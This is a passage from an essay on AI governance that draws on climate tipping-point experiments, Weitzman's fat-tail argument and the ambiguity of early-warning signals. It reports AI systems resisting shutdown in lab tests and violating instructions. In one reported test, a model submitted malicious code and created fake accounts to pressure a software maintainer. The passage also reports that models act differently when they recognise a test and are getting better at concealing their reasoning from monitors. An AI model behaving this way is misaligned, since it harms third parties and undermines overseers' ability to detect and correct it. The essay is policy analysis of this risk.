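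Warnings can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups learned that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. These groups contributed more, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. Among groups that faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start, 28% reached 150. Even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64% reached it, since doing so took three quarters of their money. This is a bad sign for any AI agreement that would require its members to give up a great deal.

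### What students and small stakes cannot show

Barrett and Dannenberg did not mention climate to their players, and they argue that the results apply to any dangerous threshold. That is reasonable for the logic of incentives, but the "0 of 10" result is not a forecast of how governments would act.

The players were risking small sums that the experimenters had given them. A government that holds back in AI may fear losing a war, and a company may fear losing its investors, but both would lose far more than €15 in a real catastrophe. Those fears discourage restraint while the larger stakes encourage it, so the experiments could understate or overstate how much governments and companies would cooperate. The players were also equals who decided alone within a single session. They could not inspect each other, compensate reluctant members or punish defectors, though treaties can arrange all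 three. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such measures, including trade restrictions, for cases where fear of the threshold is not enough.

The experiments also gave players an easier problem than governments face, because the threshold certainly existed and the players knew the odds for every value it might take. Governments have no such odds for AI, and some officials doubt that a threshold exists. Hurlstone and colleagues add that they cannot match their numbers to the real climate problem, and nobody could do so for AI either. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about where danger begins weakens the motive to cooperate, but they are a poor guide to how often states would fail.

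### Weitzman's argument about extreme risks

Some argue that this uncertainty should make people more cautious. The climate economist Martin Weitzman formalized this argument in 2009.

The expected loss from a risk is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If losses of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and so on, they contribute 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the sum never gets much above 0.11. But if the probabilities are 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each loss contributes 1, and the sum grows without limit as one includes larger losses. Statisticians call the second kind of distribution fat-tailed.

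Weitzman argued that people have so few observations of how the planet responds to very high levels of greenhouse gas that they cannot rule out extreme warming. He also assumed that further losses hurt more and more, without limit, as a society approaches ruin. Together, these premises imply that the expected loss is infinite and that people should give up almost anything to reduce it. The point about scarce observations seems even stronger for AI that far exceeds human abilities, since nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by such a system, or a long period without one.

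William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the infinite result depends on the assumption about ruin. That assumption implies that people would pay almost everything they have to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin, but they don't behave that way. Societies spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids, for example. If there is a limit to how much ruin counts, the expected loss is finite and someone has to estimate it. Weitzman accepted this, but replied that the estimate would depend heavily on where one set the limit.

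The objection helps the case for partial agreements. If the loss were infinite, a 2% chance of it would be as bad as a 9.6% chance, and only complete safety would be worth having. If the loss is finite, the agreement that covers eight of ten developers lowers the chance from 9.6% to 2% and so removes about four fifths of the expected loss. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but not a reason to reject an agreement that leaves some risk.

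### Whether AI gives few warnings

Those who favor acting early often argue that an AI catastrophe would come with little warning. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the danger that clear evidence will come too late. The panel adds that the institutions needed to assess AI independently are still "embryonic", and that most countries lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models.

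Yet the same report lists warnings: AI systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

There have also been warnings outside the laboratory, such as the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic systems that led the European Commission to question both companies. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no harm resulted.

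A government that wants to go slower and one that wants to press on can both cite that incident. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same system. Newer Claude models also attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario. But telling the model that its target was a real and uninvolved person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. The newer models also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because their character had improved or just because they were better at recognizing tests.

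Warnings of this kind may also become harder to get. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. A fall in recorded incidents might then mean either that models had become safer or that people were missing more of the incidents.

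The premise that warnings are few is wrong in 2026 but could become true later. There is plenty of evidence that AI models sometimes do what their developers forbid, but hardly any about how far the world is from a catastrophe. In the threshold experiments, only precise information about that distance changed behaviour.

### Climate warnings are contested too

Climate scientists have reliable warnings of gradual warming, because thermometers show it and the damage grows with it. Tipping points, where part of the climate system shifts abruptly and cannot easily shift back, are much closer to the case of AI, which lacks reliable warnings. Lenton (2011) reported estimates of individual thresholds ranging from 0.5 to 6 °C of warming above the level of the 1980s and 1990s.

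In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Researchers have looked for this pattern as a warning signal, and some studies have found it in climate records. But Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, describe several ways it can mislead. They ran a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation in two versions, one with a tipping point and one that changed smoothly and reversibly, and the warning signals rose significantly in both.

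Changes in the data can also produce false signals. One ocean dataset fills gaps in its early decades with average values, which makes the early record look less variable than it was and the later fluctuations look like a trend. Some kinds of tipping happen without any such signal, and researchers cannot tell from a genuine signal when the shift will come. These methods are still debated, and *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) examines when they can be trusted.

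So AI and climate share uncertainty about where the danger begins, but they differ in two other ways. First, climate scientists broadly agree on the physics that links today's warming to a later collapse of an ice sheet, whereas AI researchers have no accepted theory linking a model that breaks into a computer today to one that could cause a catastrophe. For this reason, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, consider AI's risks even harder to forecast than the climate's. Second, an ice sheet behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but the UN panel warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

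### Agreeing in advance what counts as a warning

If people disagree about what warnings mean, more incidents will not necessarily settle the disagreement. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when the meaning is hard to dispute. Rather than wait for a crisis, states could decide beforehand which events should lead to which responses. LaForge and colleagues suggest that an international observatory could identify the events and measurements that would show when risk had become unacceptable. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) likewise recommends thresholds that trigger regulation early enough to be effective.

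States could agree, for example, that if a model gains unauthorised access to outside computers during a test, its developer must pause that line of work until independent investigators have reported. They could agree to this without settling whether the model was misaligned or the test badly designed. The second experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues gives some support for linking warnings to new commitments. Players' initial pledges were a poor predictor of what they eventually paid, but the pledges they made halfway through, when some groups had just received a warning, predicted it much better.

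Negotiators would find such a rule easier to accept before an incident than after, because none of them would yet know whose developer it would stop. The rule would still depend on companies or their monitors noticing and reporting the incident, and it would not bind developers outside the agreement.
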